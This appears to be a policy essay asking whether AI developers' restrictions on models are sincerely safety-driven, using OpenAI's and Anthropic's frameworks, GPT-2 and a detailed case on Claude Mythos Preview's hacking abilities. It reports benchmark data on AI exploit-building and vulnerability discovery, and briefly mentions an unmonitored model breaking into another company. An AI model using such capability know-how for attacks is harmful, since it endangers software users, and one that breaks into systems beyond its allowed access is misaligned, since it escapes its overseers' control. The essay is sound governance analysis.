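| Critics of an AI developer | Was safety the real reason? | Nobody has settled this | The company may lose trust |

A government has to justify its restrictions because it can punish people who disobey them. A private developer that withholds a model is usually declining to sell its own product, which it may do for nearly any reason. It doesn't have to prove that the restriction is necessary, so a critic can't treat a lack of proof as a defeat for the company, as a court could for California. Critics can still challenge the developer's safety claim, because the reason it gives the public may be wrong or dishonest.

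Courts' deference to Congress doesn't carry over to AI companies. The Supreme Court deferred partly because elected legislators have to make predictions about national security with incomplete evidence. AI companies also have to make predictions, and they know their own models well, but voters can't remove their leaders, and the companies earn money from the products they are judging. Critics can therefore take a developer's expertise seriously without resolving every doubt in its favor.

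The most useful practice to borrow from Spycatcher is judging each period separately. If a developer restricts a model in April and somebody else publishes a comparable one in October, the October release doesn't count against the developer's sincerity in April. The developer's conduct after October would be better evidence, particularly if it kept the restriction and could not point to any reason it had given earlier.

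A critic can borrow from the export rules the requirement to show that what is available elsewhere is comparable in quality and sufficient in quantity, both measured against the purpose of the restriction. Developers could also copy the procedure. A company could invite outsiders to submit evidence that a restricted capability is available elsewhere, test serious claims itself and publish its answers by a fixed date. If the capability proved to be available, the company could still keep the restriction, but it could no longer claim that it didn't know.

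If the government imposed a developer's restriction on the whole industry at the developer's request, competitors would face a legal ban instead of one company's decision about its own product. The government would have to defend the ban if they challenged it in court, and the developer's sincere belief that the ban was necessary would not be enough for the court to uphold it.

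## Whether a developer applies the same standard to its own releases

If a developer restricts a dangerous capability in one of its models but not in another, critics can fairly ask it to explain the difference. Comparing a developer's own releases usually gives better evidence of its motives than finding that a rival's model had the same capability on a particular day, because the developer certainly knew about both of its own decisions and often published its reasons for them.

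Critics can check whether the developer uses the same baseline when it releases a model as when it restricts one, and whether it loosens a restriction once substitutes appear. In the earlier example, 2% of 1,000 attackers succeed without AI and 7% with the best model available today. Suppose a developer has two new models that would each give a 7% success rate. It releases the first because attackers can already do as well with an existing model, and withholds the second because it would add 50 successful attacks compared with a world without AI. Both calculations are correct, but the models are equally dangerous, and the developer has picked the baseline that supports each decision.

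A developer can apply the same baseline to two models and still make different decisions about them. One model may be much more useful to hospitals than the other, or the developer may be able to withdraw one and not the other. Those are reasons about benefits and reversibility, and the developer should present them that way instead of changing how it measures the danger.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

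Companies' safety policies can provide a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that date is fixed, a rival's later release can't take a model out of the High category.

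A rival's release can change the safeguards, however. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
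3. It finds that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Here OpenAI applies the first half of the critics' argument to itself, reasoning that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get a capability elsewhere without safeguards.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who said the clause showed that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. He also thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

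The fourth condition limits such a race, but only slightly. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective. A rival with the same clause couldn't use it to go below 20%, because its safeguards would have to stay more protective than OpenAI's. Safeguards could therefore fall to just above the level of the least careful developer's. The third condition is the main protection against this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

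OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. A critic who looks only for a declared adjustment could miss the effect of a rival's model.

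The clause may not survive OpenAI's rewrite of the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 version, so the clause was in force at least until then.

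OpenAI responded to that rating with stronger safeguards and did not argue that rivals had made them pointless. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the new measures, monitoring, now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the company's most capable training runs. This is some evidence that OpenAI holds its own models to a strict standard, but it introduced the monitoring requirement only after an unmonitored model had broken into another company.

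### Anthropic's change of standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, but a footnote contained an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

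In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the absolute standard with a collective action argument that total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for, so it separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry.

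The argument is coherent, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its models add. Anthropic also makes its money from frontier models, so it has a strong interest in believing this.

Williams and Freund still preferred the new policy to the old commitment with its exception. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used the exception whenever it wanted to proceed, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. A developer that wants to justify a restriction has the opposite incentive, since a larger marginal risk makes the restriction look more necessary. A developer that makes both kinds of argument will be tempted to change baselines between decisions.

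Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, allows arguments from marginal risk but attaches conditions. If Anthropic thinks that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain:

- how its models and protections compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
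- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to represent the public interest, must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is limited.

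These rules are an improvement, but they give executives a new incentive to conclude that marginal risk played only a minor role, or that the industry-wide risk isn't high, because either conclusion would let them avoid the additional approvals. Anthropic does have to show the full report to at least 200 employees, some of whom might object.

Appendix A of the policy describes what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that automate AI research enough to dramatically speed up progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match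 or exceed those protections, and delay until it can. In the third scenario, if a competitor has found a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to hold back when a competitor has an equally capable model with weak protections, the situation critics of restrictions usually describe. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in that case. Outsiders can't predict from the policy whether it would go beyond its written commitments and restrict its model or follow the collective-action argument and leave it unrestricted.

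They also can't easily tell whether the first two scenarios apply yet. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. But Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met it.

The policy is even less useful for judging decisions about hacking. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped the earlier references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. When the company withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, its policy contained no cyber threshold that critics could compare the decision with.

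### Two other policies

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If that wording is taken literally, a model that only matched one already available could never reach that level, so Meta didn't need a separate clause about rivals. OpenAI would still count the same model as dangerous if it gave novices enough help compared with the tools available in 2021.

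Google DeepMind, which also updated its framework that month, took a position closer to Anthropic's later one. It warned that some protections do much less for society unless all the relevant organisations adopt them, and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

Critics therefore need to check each developer's own policy. If Meta had restricted a capability already available elsewhere as "critical", it would have contradicted its own definition of the term. OpenAI could do the same without contradicting its thresholds, though it would still have to explain what the restriction achieved.

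### "Already available" as a reason to release

Developers also cite the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere to justify their own releases. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it asked whether the model had High capability in any category, whether a skilled attacker could train it to that level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. It answered no to all three, basing the last answer on worst-case tests in which existing open-weight models came close to matching the version of gpt-oss adapted for the tests.

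The first two questions use fixed thresholds, and the third compares the release with what people could already download. OpenAI therefore counted availability in favour of the release, but didn't rely on it alone.

Suppose OpenAI later withheld an open-weight model whose biological skills only matched those of downloadable models, and dismissed the match as irrelevant. OpenAI could defend this if the new model had High capability, because gpt-oss did not, and OpenAI never claimed that a match could justify releasing a model that did. If the new model was also below High, OpenAI would be ignoring the same kind of evidence it had used to justify releasing gpt-oss. It would need another reason to withhold the model, such as evidence that the old tests had missed something.

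Availability elsewhere can also justify a limited release. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking capabilities would soon spread beyond a few leading American companies, and called for wider access to defensive tools for "trusted actors". A company that believes this can check who its customers are without contradicting itself, even while others give similar models away, as long as it doesn't claim that the checks stop everyone else from getting the capability.

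Anthropic also argued that the capabilities were already available elsewhere when it objected to the government order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It can therefore hardly dismiss availability as irrelevant when critics raise it against Anthropic's own restrictions. It has to show that what others offer isn't comparable or that the restriction still achieves something. Anthropic can hold this position without lifting every restriction on a capability that others offer, because the order shut down two whole models, and blocking a few topics restricts users much less.

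### GPT-2: loosening a restriction as copies appear

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 is the best-known early example of a developer withholding a model and later releasing it. The full model, announced on February 14, 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI at first published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse.

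OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model, so a later copy would only have confirmed its prediction. It thought that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy in June but decided not to publish it after discussions with OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, were less persuaded and published a model of the same size in late August. It was trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and performed similarly to GPT-2 on standard tests.

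Meanwhile OpenAI was releasing larger versions in stages, one with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model on November 5, which was 264 days after the announcement and about ten weeks after the Brown copy.

OpenAI gave several reasons for finishing the release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and publishing the model would help researchers working on ways to detect its output. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its original plan in order to give others a test case of a complete staged release.

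The arrival of a substitute therefore didn't cause the final release, at least by OpenAI's account. A critic could object that the restriction achieved almost nothing in its last ten weeks, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could download the Brown copy. That is a good argument that the restriction was no longer justified, but a weak argument that OpenAI was insincere, because the delay was short and OpenAI had explained its plan beforehand and later released the model for free. Some researchers had accused OpenAI in February of seeking publicity, and the later release can't disprove that, because the company would already have had its publicity by then.

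The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether the restriction was justified. The original fears may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have helped a little. People who wanted to produce spam could also have used the smaller versions.

GPT-3, the next model in the series, is a useful comparison because OpenAI had begun to sell access. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. OpenAI said that the revenue would pay for research, that few outsiders could run a model that large, and that hosted access made it easier to respond to misuse. By 2023 people could download models that outperformed GPT-3, but OpenAI still hadn't published GPT-3's weights.

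The last two reasons had become much weaker by then, while the first, the commercial one, was as strong as ever. Critics should expect this pattern when a restriction has a commercial motive, but OpenAI had stated that motive from the start, so it would be unfair to call the safety reason a pretext. The comparison does suggest that developers loosen restrictions more readily when they have nothing to sell, though it isn't strong evidence because it covers only two models from one company.

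### Innocent reasons for inconsistency

A developer can change its standard because it has learned something. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had warned that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing alone.

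The two positions are compatible. The February argument was about pausing development while others carried on, whereas Anthropic was now pausing general release. Anthropic had also always kept the option of being more cautious than its policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that progress is now so fast that companies need to slow down.

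Amodei also describes a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company wants to set an example that other companies follow, which works better if it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic can therefore give a sincere safety reason for almost any decision to advance or hold back. Outsiders would learn more from these reasons if the company said beforehand when it would advance and when it would hold back.

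Different risks can also need different standards. OpenAI compares the biological help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, but compares its effect on the company's own researchers with how they worked in 2024. A developer might reasonably publish one model because its biological skills are nothing new and withhold another because of its hacking skills. To show inconsistency, a critic should therefore compare decisions about the same kind of harm, and preferably the same kind of access, since a company can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights.

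A change in the law can also lead a developer to restrict a capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with new rules in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the company's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore start restricting a capability it had previously left alone without changing its mind about the danger. Unlike most claims about motive, this explanation is easy to check, because laws have published texts and starting dates. If the company imposed the restriction long before the law took effect, or restricted much more than the law required, the restriction needs another explanation.

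## Claude Mythos Preview as a worked case

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for trying out the whole test because many people compared the model with others in the following weeks. The test of Anthropic's motives depends on what other models could do on April 7, 2026, when it announced the restriction, but much of the evidence people cite came later.

### What Anthropic claimed and restricted

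In its announcement, Anthropic claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered the model only to the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing and did not plan to release it to the public.

Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people less committed to safety, and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), predicted that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that attackers could benefit more at first if developers were careless. Anthropic therefore never claimed that it could keep the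 capability scarce for long, and a critic who points to a comparable model from a few months later is citing something the company predicted.

The company also said roughly what would end the restriction. It wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable model.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes of some of its reports, which are short codes that let anyone confirm later that a document has not changed. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, takes this as a sign of confidence, because the company would lose credibility if it could not produce the reports. The hashes are decent evidence that Anthropic believed its claims about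 the model, but they don't show why it restricted access.

### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Finding a flaw in a program is a separate step from building an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent, such as taking control of the computer. Many flaws never lead to an attack. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because attackers have to combine several to get through its layers of defence.

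Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, while attackers also need a working exploit. If public models were already good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits, withholding a model that did both would hinder attackers much more than defenders.

Anthropic's most striking evidence was about building attacks, while most of the critics' evidence is about finding flaws. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried Anthropic most in testing.

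### Could public models find the same flaws?

The best-known evidence for a match came from the security company AISLE within two days of the announcement. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE gave eight mostly small, cheap models the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, fully explained a subtler 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, and a different model described the same OpenBSD code as robust.

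AISLE had already isolated the relevant function, and its prompt for the OpenBSD flaw included a hint about the kind of arithmetic involved. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that open-weight models could find such a flaw by themselves and turn it into an attack. AISLE claimed that cheap models can do much of the analysis once a good scaffold has picked out the right code. Schneier (2026) went well beyond what AISLE tested in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, writing that a smaller model needs more scaffolding but is "also just as good".

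After a reader noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 reviews of the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 reviews of the repaired code. The perfect score in the first test was therefore partly due to the models' tendency to call any code flawed. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Its result supports the critics, because anyone had been able to download it since August 2025, but it failed a much simpler exercise that some cheaper models passed.

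Another security company, Semgrep, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, identifying the right function and part of the problem in two attempts. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three leading models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but only one of them, Opus 4.6, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and it did so only once.

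AISLE and Semgrep got broadly similar results on isolated code, but they disagree about how much of the work is left once someone has isolated it. Fort thinks a good scaffold can do the isolating, while Semgrep compares isolating the code beforehand to pulling the needle out of the haystack.

Semgrep's failed replication is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000, and Semgrep didn't test how often Mythos Preview would have found it in eight attempts at the right file. A model that finds a flaw 5% of the time has a 66% chance of missing it in all eight attempts (0.95⁸), but would almost certainly find it in a hundred. The experiment shows that public models were unreliable at this task, but a patient attacker might still have succeeded with them.

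Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports better results. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and flaws in Botan, an encryption library. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, and both models only partly succeeded on two other programs. Scanning a file cost less than $30, so scanning a thousand files would cost less than $30,000, which a criminal group could afford. But a criminal group, unlike Vidoc, would not know in advance which flaws to look for.

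### Results from curl and Firefox

Mythos Preview's results were much less impressive on curl, a free program for transferring data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for the project. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing".

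Stenberg also pointed out that this was only one project and that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so the easier problems were gone. The scan seems to have relied on reading the code, while Anthropic's own scaffold also ran the software to test suspected flaws, so the scan may not have shown what the model could do.

Mythos Preview may have missed many vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and many of them may already have been in the code in May. On November 5, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which may use a different model, reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many issues as vulnerabilities.

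Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

However, Mozilla credits better methods as well as better models. It had built a system that searched many files in parallel, tested each suspected bug and removed duplicates. Before switching to Mythos Preview, Mozilla used this system with Opus 4.6, and monthly fixes rose to 60 to 70 in February and March. Wiblin concludes from these figures that the system and the new model both made a large difference.

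According to Mozilla's breakdown, outside researchers reported 41 of the April bugs. Mozilla found another 111 by other means or fixed them in other releases, and attributes about a third of these to Mythos Preview. That leaves about 115 bugs that people found without it, more than four times the usual monthly total in 2025. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for most of the increase in April, but fixes would have risen sharply anyway. Mozilla might also have found some of the same bugs if it had kept using Opus 4.6.

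### The effect of spending

Epoch AI found a similar increase across the industry. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI doubts that this proves Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because spending on looking for them rose at the same time. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits.

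If an older model finds 10 flaws for every $10,000 spent, a company that raises its spending from $10,000 to $50,000 might find 50 flaws without any improvement in the model. To separate the effect of higher spending from that of a better model, someone would have to give the older and newer models the same budget and the same code to search, using code that nobody has searched before.

The closest thing to such a comparison came from XBOW, which sells automated tests of whether attackers can break into a website. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when both models could read the websites' source code. But Anthropic had told XBOW that the new model would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When XBOW compared models at equal running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best,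 and letting GPT-5.5 work for longer was often better.

XBOW's tests used known flaws, so they don't fully settle Epoch AI's question. But they suggest that someone with a cheaper model and more time could match much of what Mythos Preview did. The evidence on finding flaws therefore gives the critics a reasonable case.

### Could other models build the attacks?

Their case is much weaker on building attacks. ExploitBench, a test designed by academic researchers, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was able to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, on 21 of them. No other model did this with the same set-up, and only one did so with a private scaffold, on two flaws.

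A second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software. With some defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview built a working attack using the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, and the company ran these Claude models itself. But outside researchers designed both tests, and the ExploitBench team checked the results. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes building exploits as the model's biggest advance.

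Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build attacks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which followed within weeks, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. By these central estimates, Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI was shorter than its lead over the trend, at no more than about four months of typical progress.

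GPT-5.5 looked even closer to Mythos Preview in some government tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten. Schneier cited the comparison as evidence that the two models were equally good at finding vulnerabilities and added that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

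These results don't show that the models were equally good at finding unknown flaws, because the simulation tests something else. There are also too few results to rank the models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If two models were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear by chance in about 37% of such comparisons. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference on ExploitBench.

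GPT-5.5 also wasn't publicly available on April 7, and the public version has safeguards. Its release shows that Anthropic's lead was short, but not that attackers could already build equivalent attacks when Anthropic made its decision.

### Marketing and other explanations

Stenberg called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar charge. The restriction did bring Anthropic publicity. But the curl scan is evidence about the model's ability, and a company can sincerely overrate its own model. To show that Anthropic restricted the model for publicity, a critic needs evidence about the decision itself.

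Some of the exaggeration also came from people outside Anthropic. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on important global problems, said in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, and later regretted saying so. Wiblin still thought that AI had become a very serious matter for computer security, but said that Anthropic had not published enough to support the claim. It would be unfair to count such claims against the company.

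Several of the organisations that tested the model also had something to gain.

| Who | Possible interest | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | AISLE sells a security system that works with many models | The system matters more than the model |
| Semgrep | Sells tools that scan code | Models do better when another tool narrows the search |
| Ziegler | XBOW sells tests of live websites and had early access | The model is very good at reading code but needs access to the live site |
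| Mozilla | Had early access and wants users to trust Firefox | A large rise in fixes, due to the model and its own system |
| Cheng and colleagues | Work for Anthropic | A large lead in building attacks |
| Stenberg | Maintains curl and has no rival AI model to sell | One minor flaw |

All three security companies concluded that a model works best with the kind of product they sell. That may be true, but their less convenient results are more persuasive. Fort published the poor results on repaired code, and XBOW reported that the model wasn't the best value, even though Anthropic had given the company early access.

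A shortage of computing capacity is a more plausible alternative explanation for the restriction than a pure publicity stunt. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once they had used up their credits. A company that can't serve everyone has to limit demand, but Anthropic could have done that with high prices or a waiting list, without announcing that the model was dangerous or choosing organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic denied that computing capacity was a constraint. A shortage could still have made the restriction less costly for the company.

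The White House reportedly opposed giving about 70 more companies access, which can help explain why access stayed narrow. But Anthropic had already restricted the model when it proposed the expansion, so that opposition can't explain the original decision.

### What happened between June and December

On June 9, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards on hacking requests. The company had said in April that it would do roughly this.

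The timing doesn't prove that safeguards were the reason for the delay. GPT-5.5 had given customers an alternative by then, and Anthropic may also have obtained more computing capacity. The restrictions Anthropic kept are better evidence. If a shortage of computing capacity had been the only reason for the delay, Anthropic would have had no reason to block hacking requests in particular once everyone could use the model. The original, discreet limit on helping people build cutting-edge AI is harder to explain by the danger Anthropic had described in April, because that limit also hindered competitors.

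Other developers introduced restrictions too, such as OpenAI's registration requirement for security work and Z.AI's two-week head start for selected partners. These companies had no interest in making Anthropic's warning look credible, so their decisions are modest evidence that people in the industry took the danger seriously. But they could also have been copying a successful marketing strategy or trying to please their governments.

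In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 about three months later, in August. Anthropic's staff judged its capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's, though others thought it was still behind. If Anthropic's staff were right, the company had overestimated how long defenders would have.

On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved the members of Project Glasswing into it. Security professionals can apply to the program for one of three levels of access. On November 4, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The company had reduced the model's hacking ability, but the model still did far better than its predecessor on a hacking test.

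CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

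This is the best evidence that ordinary attackers had found usable substitutes by the autumn. It doesn't show that those substitutes were as good as Mythos Preview, and attackers who mostly succeed against poorly protected systems may not need anything that good. We can infer little from it about April, when the available open models were weaker.

### Judging the four steps

The claim that the capability was available elsewhere was partly true in April for finding flaws but, on the public evidence, false for building attacks. Public models could recognise several of the showcase flaws, especially when someone pointed them to the right code, and a determined searcher could probably have found some without that help. Nothing published then or since shows a model that was public on April 7 building attacks nearly as well as Mythos Preview. By December the claim was much stronger, though people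 still disagreed about how close the best open-weight models had come.

Nobody has shown whether the restriction prevented much harm. It gave Mozilla time to fix 271 bugs before attackers could use the same model to look for them. Other projects were slower, and by late May maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Mozilla could also have fixed its bugs after a public release, so the restriction helped only by preventing attacks that would have happened before it finished. Wiblin points out that the lack of visible disasters is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, since safeguards may have worked, attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology, or successful break-ins may have gone unnoticed. The delay probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from small to considerable.

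**A developer moved by safety would have seen this and would not have restricted the model.** This step fails for the April decision. Anthropic had just seen the number of working Firefox exploits rise from 2 to 181 and had good reason to think the capability was new. However, it was comparing the model with its own earlier one, and its case would have been stronger if it had also published results for its rivals' best models. Anthropic expected others to catch up soon, which is a reason to give defenders a short head start rather than none.

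The availability of similar models barely supports the claim that a motive other than safety is likelier. In the earlier illustration, a safety-minded developer restricted a capability 30% of the time if it was already available elsewhere and 90% of the time if it wasn't, while a competitive developer restricted it 60% of the time in either case. If there was a 10% chance that attackers already had a model equally good at building attacks, the safety-minded developer would restrict 84% of the time overall. Someone who began with even odds between the two motives should then, after seeing the restriction, put the probability of a competitive motive at about 42%.

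That result depends on how often a competitive developer would restrict an unmatched capability. If it would do so 90% of the time as well, its overall rate of restriction rises to 87% and the probability of a competitive motive to 51%. A reader who thinks Anthropic was mainly worried about models finding flaws might put the chance of a match at 50%, which makes the probability of a competitive motive 50% and 56% under the same two assumptions. These percentages are invented, but under all of them the argument from availability changes the reader's initial estimate by only a few points.

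Other evidence is somewhat stronger. Anthropic gave the model to its competitor Google, said in advance what kind of safeguards it was waiting for, and kept blocking hacking requests after it had released a similar model to everyone. These actions are more likely if the company was sincerely worried about attacks. The publicity and a possible shortage of computing capacity make it unlikely that safety was the only consideration. A reader with no strong opinion of Anthropic should therefore conclude that the safety motive was probably sincere and probably mixed with others.

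The same reader can be more sceptical about restrictions that remain in December. Anthropic's staff have written that open-weight models with similar capabilities have arrived, so the company can no longer justify a restriction by the head start it gave defenders in April. It could still argue that its safeguards stop novices who can't run an open-weight model, or that the newer Mythos 5.2 can do things that open-weight models can't. Anthropic could test both claims and publish the results.
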